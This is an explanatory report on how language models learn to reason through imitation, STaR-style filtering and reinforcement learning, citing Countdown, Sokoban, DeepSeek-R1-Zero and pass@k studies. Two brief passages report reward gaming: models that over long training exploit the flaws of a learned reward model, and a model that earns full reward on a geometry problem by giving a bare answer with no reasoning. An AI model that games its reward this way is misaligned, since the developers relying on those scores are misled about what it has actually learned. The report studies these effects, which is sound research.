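The comparison favors the search model, though, because a problem counts as solved if a correct path appears anywhere in the output, and the search model can try many paths while the solution-only model tries one. A fairer test would let the solution-only model use the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to carry out a search in text, but weaker evidence that search traces teach it to choose better steps. Carrying out the search is still an achievement, because the model has to do the arithmetic and keep track of the remaining numbers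 itself. It made about two arithmetic errors per search and solved slightly fewer problems than the programs did on average.

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, trained models on traces of A* search, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* always continues from the position with the lowest value of

c + h

where c is the number of steps taken so far and h is an estimate of the steps that remain. A line in the trace such as "create 0 1 c1 c2" records that A* has found position (0, 1), one step from the start and an estimated two from the goal. The finished plan follows the trace. The researchers trained some models on traces and plans, and others on plans alone.

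The traces helped less in Sokoban than in Countdown. The table shows the percentage of 200 unseen puzzles for which each model found an optimal plan. A dash means no reported result.

| Parameters | Plans only | Traces and plans | After three rounds on its own shorter traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million | 86.8 | 90.8 | 93.7 |
| 175 million | 90.0 | 93.2 | – |
| 757 million | 92.2 | – | – |

A model can evidently learn a good deal of planning from finished plans. In mazes, search traces helped most with 100,000 training examples or fewer, and with enough data the plans-only model matched the weakest trace-trained model. But the plans-only model's accuracy fell much faster as the mazes grew. Lehnert and colleagues attribute this to the extra computation that a written search allows, since the plans-only model has to get from the puzzle to the plan with no intermediate steps.

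### Another round, on the model's own output

After imitation training, both groups fine-tuned their models on selected examples of the models' own output. Gandhi and colleagues had their model search for solutions to the training problems, kept 100,000 successful searches and fine-tuned the original model on them. Three rounds of this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. A reinforcement learning algorithm that rewarded correct and short searches raised it by about 6, so the choice between filtering and reinforcement learning made little difference here.

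The improved models also solved about 36% of the training problems on which the recorded search had failed, although another of the twelve programs they had imitated might have solved those problems. On a harder set of 10,000 problems that none of the programs could solve, the models solved about 4%.

Lehnert and colleagues selected for short searches. Their 45-million-parameter model made 32 attempts at each training puzzle, and the shortest attempt with an optimal plan replaced the original trace if it was shorter. After three rounds of fine-tuning, the model, now called Searchformer, wrote traces 26.8% shorter than those of A* on puzzles it solved optimally. The share of optimal plans rose from 90.8% to 93.7%, but both figures have a standard error of 1.6 points, so that gain is much less certain than the improvement in trace length. Every stage of training used an ordinary prediction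 loss.

### STaR, which needs only the answers

Search programs exist for Countdown and Sokoban, but nobody has a program that writes out the reasoning for an everyday question. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, showed that a model can write its own training examples if someone supplies the answers. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, repeats four steps:

1. The model sees a few worked examples, typically ten, and then writes a rationale (a short chain of thought) and an answer for each training question.
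2. A program keeps the rationales that led to the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the prompt reveals the correct answer as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale. If this one ends in the correct answer, it joins the training data without the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and the new model starts the next round.

One question in the paper asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. Suppose the model writes a rationale and chooses "fruit market". The program discards that rationale and prompts the model again with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The model might then reason that the answer should be somewhere groceries go before the customer pays. The training data omits the hint, so the model appears to have worked out the answer unaided.

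Without the hints, the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) applies a related method to Countdown. It replaces a step in the model's failed search with a step from a known solution, then has the model continue from there.

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions like the one about grapes, and GSM8K contains school math problems. The table shows accuracy in percent.

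| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR's score nearly equalled the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model that was 30 times larger and fine-tuned on answers alone. On GSM8K, STaR nearly doubled the score from fine-tuning on answers alone, but the model still failed nine problems in ten. STaR with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32% in a single round.

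STaR checks only the final answer, so it keeps some bad reasoning. With five options per question, a model that guesses is right 20% of the time, and STaR then trains it on whatever it wrote before the lucky guess. Sampling at a higher temperature to collect more correct answers made the final models worse, because more of those answers came with faulty rationales. STaR may have another drawback, since *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that it often harms a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy.

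Like reinforcement learning, STaR needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. It failed even on arithmetic with GPT-2, a smaller and older model than GPT-J. STaR builds on the ability a model gained in pretraining, rather than creating reasoning from nothing, by making successful attempts more common.

### Why filtering counts as selection

Each update in STaR uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning, so one could describe the method as a model imitating itself. Zelikman and colleagues point out that it also approximates a policy gradient. The connection takes only a few lines of algebra. If a correct attempt y earns a reward R(y) of 1 and any other attempt earns 0, the model's success rate on problem x is

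s = Σ_y p(y | x) · R(y)

Among successful attempts only, the probability of y is p⁺(y) = p(y | x) · R(y) / s. The policy gradient is then

∇J = Σ_y p(y | x) · R(y) · ∇ log p(y | x)

= s · Σ_y p⁺(y) · ∇ log p(y | x)

The last sum is the direction in which supervised fine-tuning on the successful attempts would move the model. With a reward of 0 or 1, the policy gradient is the success rate times the imitation gradient on successes. Practical versions also subtract the average reward, which mainly reduces the noise in the updates and leaves the average update unchanged.

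The factor s affects how much weight training gives each problem. Suppose the model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. The policy gradient multiplies the first problem's imitation gradient by 0.5 and the second's by 0.01. A filter that keeps one correct solution to each problem weights them equally, so it gives the harder problem more weight than the policy gradient does, provided that sampling finds a solution. This filter raises the logarithm of the success rate instead of the success rate itself.

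The identity is exact only while the attempts come from the current model. STaR takes many training steps on one batch, and ordinary fine-tuning never refreshes its data. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, cover this case with a weaker result: when the reward is sparse, fine-tuning on curated data maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. The proof, which *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* sets out, gives each successful attempt in the data the weight

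u = probability under the new model / probability under the model that wrote it

The average of u over the data, with failures counted as zero, is the new model's true success rate. Fine-tuning works with log u instead, and for every positive u,

u ≥ 1 + log u

If the model hasn't changed, u is 1 and both sides are equal. If a correct attempt has become four times as likely, the left side is 4 and the right side is about 2.4. The further the model moves from the source of its data, the less closely the imitation objective follows its actual success.

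Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting the training examples by u. They report 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and describe their variants as competitive with more advanced reinforcement learning algorithms. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), by another group, reports a test in which the weighting raised a small model's average on five mathematics benchmarks only from 30.28 to 31.86, and some scores with other models fell below those of plain fine-tuning. That paper promotes a competing method, so its comparison isn't neutral either.

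Using fresh samples may matter more than how the samples are weighted. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), training on successes alone tends to keep a model close to the one that produced them, so it can improve only so much before it has to generate new ones. This agrees with DeepSeek's small experiment, in which training on fresh answers worked better than training on answers from the starting model.

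Imitation can be written as a policy gradient without being selection. *GFT* (2026) derives ordinary fine-tuning on an expert's answers this way, with a reward of 1 for reproducing the expert's answer exactly and a weight that grows as the model's probability for that answer shrinks. The model can earn that reward only by copying. STaR is selection-based learning, whatever its loss is called, because its reward depends on the final answer and can therefore go to a rationale that no person ever wrote.

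### When reinforcement learning should still win

Reinforcement learning often does better in practice, which is puzzling if the two kinds of training are so similar. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is especially hard to explain for training on human preferences. Developers can train a model directly on pairs of answers that people have compared (offline training), or first train a reward model on the same pairs and then use it to score fresh answers from the language model (online training). The reward model is trained only on those pairs, so the fresh answers add no information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods reach the same solution if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and the language model can represent equivalent sets of functions.

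In their experiments, however, online training consistently won. They trained models to summarise text, using the same data, starting model and optimiser for both methods, and found a gap of about 10–12 points in how often GPT-4o preferred the summaries. Adding prompts to give the online method nearly three times as much data barely helped, so the number of samples doesn't seem to explain the gap.

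Swamy and colleagues propose that for many tasks a checker is simpler than a generator, and a simpler function takes fewer examples to learn. In their maze example, a network that recognises good paths only has to check that a path reaches the goal without crossing walls, while a network that produces them has to learn the right direction in every cell. Online training learns the simple checker first, then considers only generators that do well by some simple checker, whereas offline training has to search among all possible generators.

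If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when checking is no easier than generating. Two experiments tested such cases. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and online training improved results by at most about one percentage point. The second replaced human-like judgements with a score for overlap with a reference summary. A checker for that score has to know the reference, and a model that knows the reference can write it, and online training brought no improvement in this case.

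The two results support the hypothesis, though very short summaries may also leave little room for improvement. All the experiments concern summarisation, so applying the argument to reasoning is an extrapolation, though a natural one. Checking a four-number Countdown solution takes three arithmetic operations, while finding one may take a search through hundreds of sequences of operations. Similarly, in STaR, comparing an answer with a key is much easier than writing a good rationale.

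The theorem also does not cover an exact checker, because a checker can supply information that the demonstrations lack. But the hypothesis implies that the gap between imitation and reinforcement learning should close with unlimited data, because the examples would determine the right output in every situation. If the hypothesis is right, reinforcement learning does better because good demonstrations are scarce, not because imitation is unable to represent what reinforcement learning learns.

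### Rewarding thoughts that predict the next word

STaR needs questions with known answers, which are rare compared with ordinary text. But ordinary text also supplies answers of a kind, since a model's prediction of the next word can be checked against the word that actually follows. Several methods from 2025 use this to apply reinforcement learning during pretraining, or at least to pretraining data.

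In Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, the model reads part of a text, writes a chain of thought and guesses what comes next. The reward is

r = 1 if the guess exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, otherwise r = 0

In RPT, the model makes eight attempts to predict the token at each position, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more likely. RPT skips tokens that a small model predicts easily, because reasoning would add little there.

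*RLP* (2025) scores the thought itself, by how much it improves the prediction of the actual next token:

r(c) = log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c) − log p̄(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here c is the thought and xₜ is the actual next token. The baseline p̄ is a slowly updated average of the same network and predicts the token without the thought. Because the baseline improves along with the network, a thought gets little credit for improvements that would have happened anyway.

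The sum from the beginning of the report shows the difference. On a page that reads "3 + 4 × 5 = 23", the model gives 23 a probability of 0.2. Suppose the probability rises to 0.9 after the model writes "4 × 5 = 20, and 3 + 20 = 23". RLP's reward is log(0.9 / 0.2), or about 1.5. RPT's reward is 1 if the model then guesses 23. On the page where a pupil wrote 35, the same correct thought would lower the probability of the next token, so it would earn a negative reward from RLP and a reward of 0 from RPT. Both methods reward thoughts that help predict what people wrote, which usually but not always favours good reasoning.

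The rewards also differ in what they encourage the model to predict. If a sentence continues with "size" 60% of the time and "and" 40% of the time, a model trained with RPT gets an average reward of 0.6 by always guessing "size", but only 0.52 by guessing in the true proportions. RPT therefore favours the most probable guess over accurate probabilities. RLP uses log-probabilities, as ordinary pretraining does, so it rewards a thought that makes the right token more likely even if another token is still the most likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason about the whole next segment of text instead of a single token.

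### What the RPT results can support

Dong and colleagues started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had learned to reason by copying a model trained with reinforcement learning. They trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. As a control, they gave the same starting model more next-token training on the same texts. They then trained the starting model and both further-trained versions briefly with RLVR on 256 questions and tested them on 200 others. The table shows accuracy in percent.

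| Model | Next token, easy positions | Next token, hard positions | Test questions before RLVR | Test questions after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6 | 20.4 | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| More next-token training | – | – | 10.7 | 13.0 |
| RPT | 45.1 | 23.8 | 56.3 | 58.3 |

The starting model's next-token accuracy was measured by having it predict directly, without reasoning first. When it had to reason before guessing, it got only 3.3% of the easy positions right, so RPT must have partly taught it how to do this unusual task. The trained model also did slightly better on general tests such as MMLU-Pro, where its score rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

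RPT scored 5 points higher than the starting model, a reasonable sign that practising prediction with reasoning carries over to solving problems. Its much larger lead over the control is weaker evidence, because the control's additional next-token training cut the model's score from 51.2% to 10.7%, which looks like damage to an existing skill. The training texts were solutions written by people, and they probably disrupted the long chains of thought that the model had learned to write. The drop is therefore weak evidence about next-token prediction as a way to train a model in the first place.

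Using the same texts also does not equalise the amount of computing. Over 1,000 training steps, each with 256 positions and eight attempts per position, RPT generated about two million chains of thought, while next-token training only processes the texts. A fair comparison would give the control the same amount of computing and enough varied text to make use of it. Dong and colleagues do show that RPT's accuracy rises smoothly with more computing, but they fitted a curve with three adjustable parameters to six checkpoints.

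### Does general intelligence need reward from the start?

The 2025 position paper *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* makes a much stronger claim in its title. If the claim is right, adding reinforcement learning only after next-token pretraining will not produce general intelligence, however well it works on particular tasks.

RPT can't establish this, despite its name. Its starting model had already been pretrained on next-token prediction and then trained to imitate a reasoning model. The improvement shows that rewards on ordinary text can help such a model, which is compatible with the usual order of training. STaR's results suggest a difficulty for the claim, because GPT-2 succeeded too rarely to learn from its own attempts. A language model with random weights would write random thoughts, and hardly any would lead to a correct guess and earn a reward. RLP's graded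 reward should reduce this problem, since a thought can earn some reward without producing a correct guess, but a meaningless thought will seldom help with prediction at all.

Board games provide the best evidence for starting with reward. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and surpassed a program that had started from human games. But even random play in Go produces a winner to learn from, while open-ended reasoning has no such dependable signal. The Sokoban agents learned to plan from reward alone, so prediction isn't necessary for planning, but this doesn't show that reward is necessary for general intelligence.

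The claim that reasoning requires reinforcement learning also has to account for the cases in which imitation worked. Before any reward or filtering, Gandhi and colleagues' model could search and backtrack on new Countdown problems, and the plans-only Sokoban models found optimal plans for most unseen puzzles. A defender of the claim could reply that these are narrow skills, and that programs produced the searches and plans the models learned from. That reply is fair, but it changes the claim to one about generality. Testing that claim would require training two models from scratch with equal computing, one on reward and one on prediction, and comparing them on kinds of problem that neither had practised.

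## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a large test of how much reinforcement learning can improve a model that has only learned to predict text. Developers usually train a base model to imitate worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped that stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. They suspected that human solutions would limit the model, partly because people often leave out how they checked their work or changed their minds.

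The researchers prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of tags. A program gave separate rewards for a correct answer and for using the tags. It compared mathematical answers with a reference and ran the model's code on test cases, but it didn't score the reasoning. The researchers avoided using a neural network to score answers, because models tend to exploit such a network's flaws over long training.

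### One group of 16 answers

R1-Zero learned through GRPO, the on-policy method from *DeepSeekMath*. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and answer i received the advantage

A(i) = (r(i) − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The earlier calculation for 3 + 4 × 5 subtracted the mean but did not divide by the standard deviation. Without the reward for tags, a group with 4 correct answers out of 16 has a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so each correct answer gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The table gives the results for other groups.

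| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Sum over the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 |

A lone correct answer gets more than twice the weight that each correct answer gets when there are four. But the total weight on correct answers is greatest when half of the model's answers are correct.

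GRPO also limits how much one batch can change the model, and a small penalty discourages the model from diverging from a reference copy. Guo and colleagues replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could still become very different from its base model. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million of its own answers. The researchers put the cost at $202,000.

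### Longer answers and the word "wait"

R1-Zero's average score with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition for school students. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer, although the reward didn't depend on length. Guo and colleagues also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after step 8,000. One intermediate version interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. The researchers describe this as self-evolution and say sophisticated reasoning appeared without anyone teaching it.

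The word counts are weaker evidence than the scores. The list includes "but" and "however", and longer answers contain more of most words, so the counts could rise even if the model reflected no more often per page. The use of "wait" also surged around step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length.

Reflection occurs in base models too. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes the base model Qwen2.5-7B's answer to an AIME problem about how many residents of a town own four things. The model gets a negative number, writes that there must be an error and starts again. It then reaches a contradiction, tries another approach and gets the correct answer, 73. The paper also cites three studies that trace reflective behaviour to base models, including *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*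 (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

So reinforcement learning probably made reflection much more common rather than creating it. Guo and colleagues support this account in an appendix, where they write that V3-Base had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. It could therefore produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning selected the good ones.

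### The same base model, trained by imitation

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek built the more usable R1 by alternating between imitation and reinforcement learning, and the intermediate versions are useful to compare.

| Version | Training | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Pretraining only | 15.6 |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9 |
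| R1 Dev1 | SFT of V3-Base on a few thousand rewritten R1-Zero traces | 59.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on Dev1 | 74.0 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT of V3-Base on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning traces | 78.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on Dev3 | 79.8 |

Dev3 matched R1-Zero without any reinforcement learning of its own. The reasoning traces it was trained on came mostly from Dev2, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers, so this is a clear case of inherited selection. Once reward had helped produce the traces, next-token training was enough to teach the skill to another copy of the base model. DeepSeek used the same examples to train several smaller models.

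A few thousand examples seem far too few to teach competition mathematics from nothing, so V3-Base must already have had most of the ability reflected in Dev1's score. But those examples had been filtered for correct answers, so the score doesn't show what training on unselected text would have achieved.

### When more attempts reverse the ranking

Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model can't solve at all. In mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR on six benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics with images, usually starting from instruction-tuned models.

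With one attempt, the RLVR models were clearly better. But as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model was ahead by about 9% at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a list of programming problems, the RLVR model solved 20, and the base model had solved all but one of them.

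Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but reduces the range of problems it can solve. This can happen when training favours an approach that works on most problems over a rare one that some problems need. The policy-gradient models in the graph experiments similarly lost alternative routes.

Yue and colleagues contrast this with Go, where self-play kept producing better strategies. A language model can't start from random attempts as AlphaGo Zero did, so it relies on its pretraining. Pretraining also determines which attempts the model makes, and an attempt unlike anything it has learned will usually be nonsense. On this view, pretraining makes reinforcement learning possible but also limits the strategies it can find.

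### How much narrower does the model become?

The team also tracked Qwen2.5-7B during a single GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows pass@1 and pass@256, in percent, on the training problems, new problems from the same source, and the MATH500 benchmark.

| Steps | Training, k = 1 | Training, k = 256 | New, k = 1 | New, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
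| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on new ones, and pass@256 on new problems fell by 4.4. This looks like overfitting, so some of the narrowing may come from reusing the same 2,000 problems for too long, and a larger, more varied set might reduce it.

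The base model also didn't always score higher at large k. Yue and colleagues trained models with six reinforcement learning algorithms, and all six scored slightly above the base model on MATH500 at k = 256. Three also did so on the new competition problems. The differences are tiny, so the models from these short runs are better described as about level with the base model than as narrower.

Yue and colleagues tested two other explanations. They raised the RLVR model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, but this did not close the gap, so lost variety is only part of the cause. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 improved the results at large k, but the base model still did better. They leave open whether much more training could change that.

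### Twenty-nine newly solved problems

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with a smaller, more direct test in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found 29 school math problems from GSM8K that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token. They then let the base model try each problem 64 times. It solved 60% within 4 attempts, 91% within 16 and all 29 within 64.

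The base model solved these problems in 23.5% of attempts on average, far too often for them to be good candidates for a new ability. The check shows that it can be misleading to count a problem as newly solved because the base model failed it once, but it can't show what happens on problems that a base model almost never solves.

### Right answers for bad reasons

Lucky guesses could also explain some of the base models' success at large k, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they judged the base model's reasoning valid for five of seven problems and unclear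 for one, and the RLVR model's valid for four of six.

Luck therefore seems to help both models about equally, although the AIME samples are very small. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is much less of a problem because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

Reasoning judged "valid" can still contain errors. The answer about the town's residents is one of two that Yue and colleagues chose as examples of correct reasoning by the base model. In its final attempt, the model sets up the right equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It also gets 805 for a sum that should be 905. The errors cancel, so the model reaches the correct answer, 73, partly by accident. Reinforcement learning that made its arithmetic reliable would be a real improvement, but pass@k on this problem would not reflect it.

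### Twenty steps at 10% or 95%

Other researchers report that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that its base model cannot. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning for longer than usual and found tasks on which the base model failed at every number of attempts (k) they tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that orders problems from easy to hard.

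Failure at every tested k doesn't prove that the base model's chance is zero. Even a negligible chance is hard to interpret, as Byrnes's example of a problem with 20 dependent steps showed. The table adds two success rates between his 10% and 95%:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of success in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10²⁰ | About 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷ |
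| 50% | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 4,000 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 95% |
| 95% | 36% | Almost 100% |

A model with 50% accuracy per step has learned much more than one with 10%, but both would score about zero on a benchmark of such problems. As per-step accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, pass@256 rises from almost zero to 95%.

Reinforcement learning on the 20-step problem alone could not improve a model that gets each step right 10% of the time, because practically no attempt would earn a reward. But the same model solves a two-step problem 1% of the time, so about 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. Training on short problems could make each step more reliable until the model sometimes solved longer ones. This is a good reason to expect a curriculum to help, at least where long problems use the same steps as short ones.

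The same arithmetic weakens another of Yue and colleagues' arguments. They took 16 answers from the RLVR model to each of two AIME problems and measured their perplexity under the base model, which is lower when the base model gives the tokens higher probability on average. It was about as low as for the base model's own most predictable answers, so Yue and colleagues infer that the base model would be likely to write the RLVR model's answers. But perplexity averages over the whole answer, so it can stay low even when a few decisive tokens are improbable. In a 1,000-token solution with 20 decisive tokens, lowering the probability of each from 95% to 10% raises the perplexity by only about 5%, yet it reduces the chance of choosing all 20 correctly from 36% to 1 in 10²⁰.

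### A new ability or a more reliable one?

In the 20-step example, both descriptions are partly right. The base model could already do every individual step that the trained model can, so reinforcement learning has made the model more reliable. But the base model couldn't solve the whole problem in any feasible number of attempts, so in practice the ability to solve it is new.

If pretraining supplies every reasoning step and reinforcement learning makes those steps reliable, then prediction alone has taught the model to reason in short chains of steps, and reinforcement learning lengthens the chains. The case that reinforcement learning created the reasoning would be stronger if the trained model used a kind of step that its base model never takes.

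Pass@k on complete problems can't separate these cases. A better test would give the base model part of a correct solution and measure how often it takes the next important step. If it did so 10% of the time at each point, greater reliability would explain the trained model's success. If it never took a particular step, even after many samples, that step would be a good candidate for something reinforcement learning added.

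### What changes inside the model

Researchers can also compare a model's activations before and after training. In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues tracked the internal features of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct across 13 stages of GRPO training. Most of the change was in about ten features near the model's output. The features that grew stronger responded to things like line breaks, arithmetic operators and the markers around formulas, while those that weakened responded more to the people, objects and units in the problem.

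Much of the early improvement was in how the model presented its answers. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 17.5%, but the share that were correct in any format changed much less. Strengthening the same features in the starting model, without any training, raised the share that were both correct and in the required format to 19.2%. Better presentation may also account for part of the improvement in Yue and colleagues' pass@1 scores, because they gave the base models no example answers to follow, and those models often wrote badly formatted or meaningless text.

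Formatting can't explain all of the improvement, though. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30% to 40.8%. They also found a small set of arithmetic reasoning features that the model needs to do well, but strengthening those features in the starting model recovered only a small part of the improvement. Apparently the model has to use them at the right moments, and strengthening them doesn't achieve that. These experiments all used very small models, and the changes in a model the size of R1-Zero could be quite different.

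*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that the effect depends on how hard the training problems are. The researchers sorted problems by how often the starting model solved them in eight attempts. Problems of medium difficulty helped most, and they strengthened features for both calculation and multi-step reasoning. Easy problems mainly strengthened calculation and direct answers, at the expense of deliberate reasoning. Leaving out the hardest problems gave better results than training on the full set.

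Training on a single hard problem sometimes left the model worse than it started. On one geometry problem, the model gave the answer, 40, with no reasoning and earned the full reward. GRPO gives a lone success like this a large advantage, so one lucky guess can seriously harm the model's performance. This makes it harder to go beyond the base model, because the problems from which the model could learn most are also those where rewards are least reliable.

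### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

A model also needs useful behaviours for reward to strengthen. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave a Qwen model and a Llama model the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, the number game from *Stream of Search*. Qwen improved greatly and Llama did not. They traced the difference to behaviours that Qwen showed before the training, such as verifying results and backtracking from dead ends.

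They then had Llama imitate examples of these behaviours before reinforcement learning began, and after that it improved too, even when the examples ended in wrong solutions. Llama had evidently lacked the habit of checking and trying again, and it could learn that habit from examples the researchers had selected for showing these behaviours, whether or not the answers were correct.

This fits the way GRPO works. Comparing the 16 answers can't show that backtracking helps if none of them backtracks. But if two do and both succeed, training makes backtracking more common. Imitation can supply the first few instances, and reward can then make backtracking a regular part of how the model solves problems.

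Results from one family of models may not carry over to another. Most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested belong to the Qwen family, which seems to have useful habits before reinforcement learning, so there may have been less for it to add. Qwen's developers haven't published its pretraining data, so outsiders can't easily check where those habits came from.

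## Controlled experiments where all the training data are known

By using artificial tasks and writing the training data themselves, researchers can avoid the uncertainty about what models like Qwen learned in pretraining. Some of the experiments below train a model from scratch on this data. Others start from a pretrained model but use invented rules that its earlier training can't have covered.

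### Parity, with and without written steps

Parity is a standard problem of this kind. The question is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The answer for 10110 is yes (1), because it has three. A person can work it out by going through the string and keeping a running answer:

| Bits read so far | 1 | 10 | 101 | 1011 | 10110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

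Each running answer depends only on the previous answer and one new bit. A model trained on text that includes these running answers has to learn just one easy rule, which is to flip the answer whenever the new bit is 1.

Parity is much harder to learn from strings and final answers alone. Changing any bit changes the answer, so a model that uses only 49 of 50 bits still does no better than guessing. Training therefore has no partial progress to build on, much as in the path-star task. There are also about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits, far too many to memorise. Researchers believe that the number of examples a neural network needs grows exponentially with the length of the string. Even a shallow transformer can represent parity, so the network's size isn't the obstacle.

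Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proves that written steps help with far more than parity. For any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset from which a next-token predictor can learn to approximate it. This holds even for a linear predictor, which scores each possible next token by a weighted sum over the earlier ones and picks the highest. A linear predictor can't find the parity of two bits, a and b, in one step. But it can if it first writes a token c that records whether both bits are 1:

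c = 1 if a + b > 1.5, otherwise 0

parity = 1 if a + b − 2c > 0.5, otherwise 0

Picking a token turns a weighted sum into a 0 or 1, which the next sum can use. A long enough chain of these steps can run any efficient program.

The chain is also easy to learn, because the training text supplies the correct earlier steps (teacher forcing), which makes each step a small problem of its own. If a model gets each of 50 steps wrong at most 0.1% of the time, it makes an error somewhere in at most 5% of its solutions. Teacher forcing badly hurt learning in the path-star task, where the first node didn't follow easily from anything before it, but it helps here because every step in a written parity solution follows easily from the earlier text.

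Longer solutions can make up for a simpler model. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens needed to learn a function its length complexity, and shows that parity can be learned with far fewer steps than there are bits if each step is more complex, which takes more data or computation. In an experiment, a plain network with 775 million parameters and no attention learned to multiply two four-digit numbers from worked examples, and did about as well as a transformer with 7 billion parameters.

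So prediction can, in principle, produce reasoning. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable dataset exists. That dataset has to spell out the computation, so someone must already know how to do it, and ordinary text leaves out many of the steps.

### How reward makes rare solutions common

Tsilivis and colleagues studied a more realistic case, in which only some of the training examples include intermediate steps. Each example gives 50 bits and their parity, and a proportion p of the examples also give the running parity.

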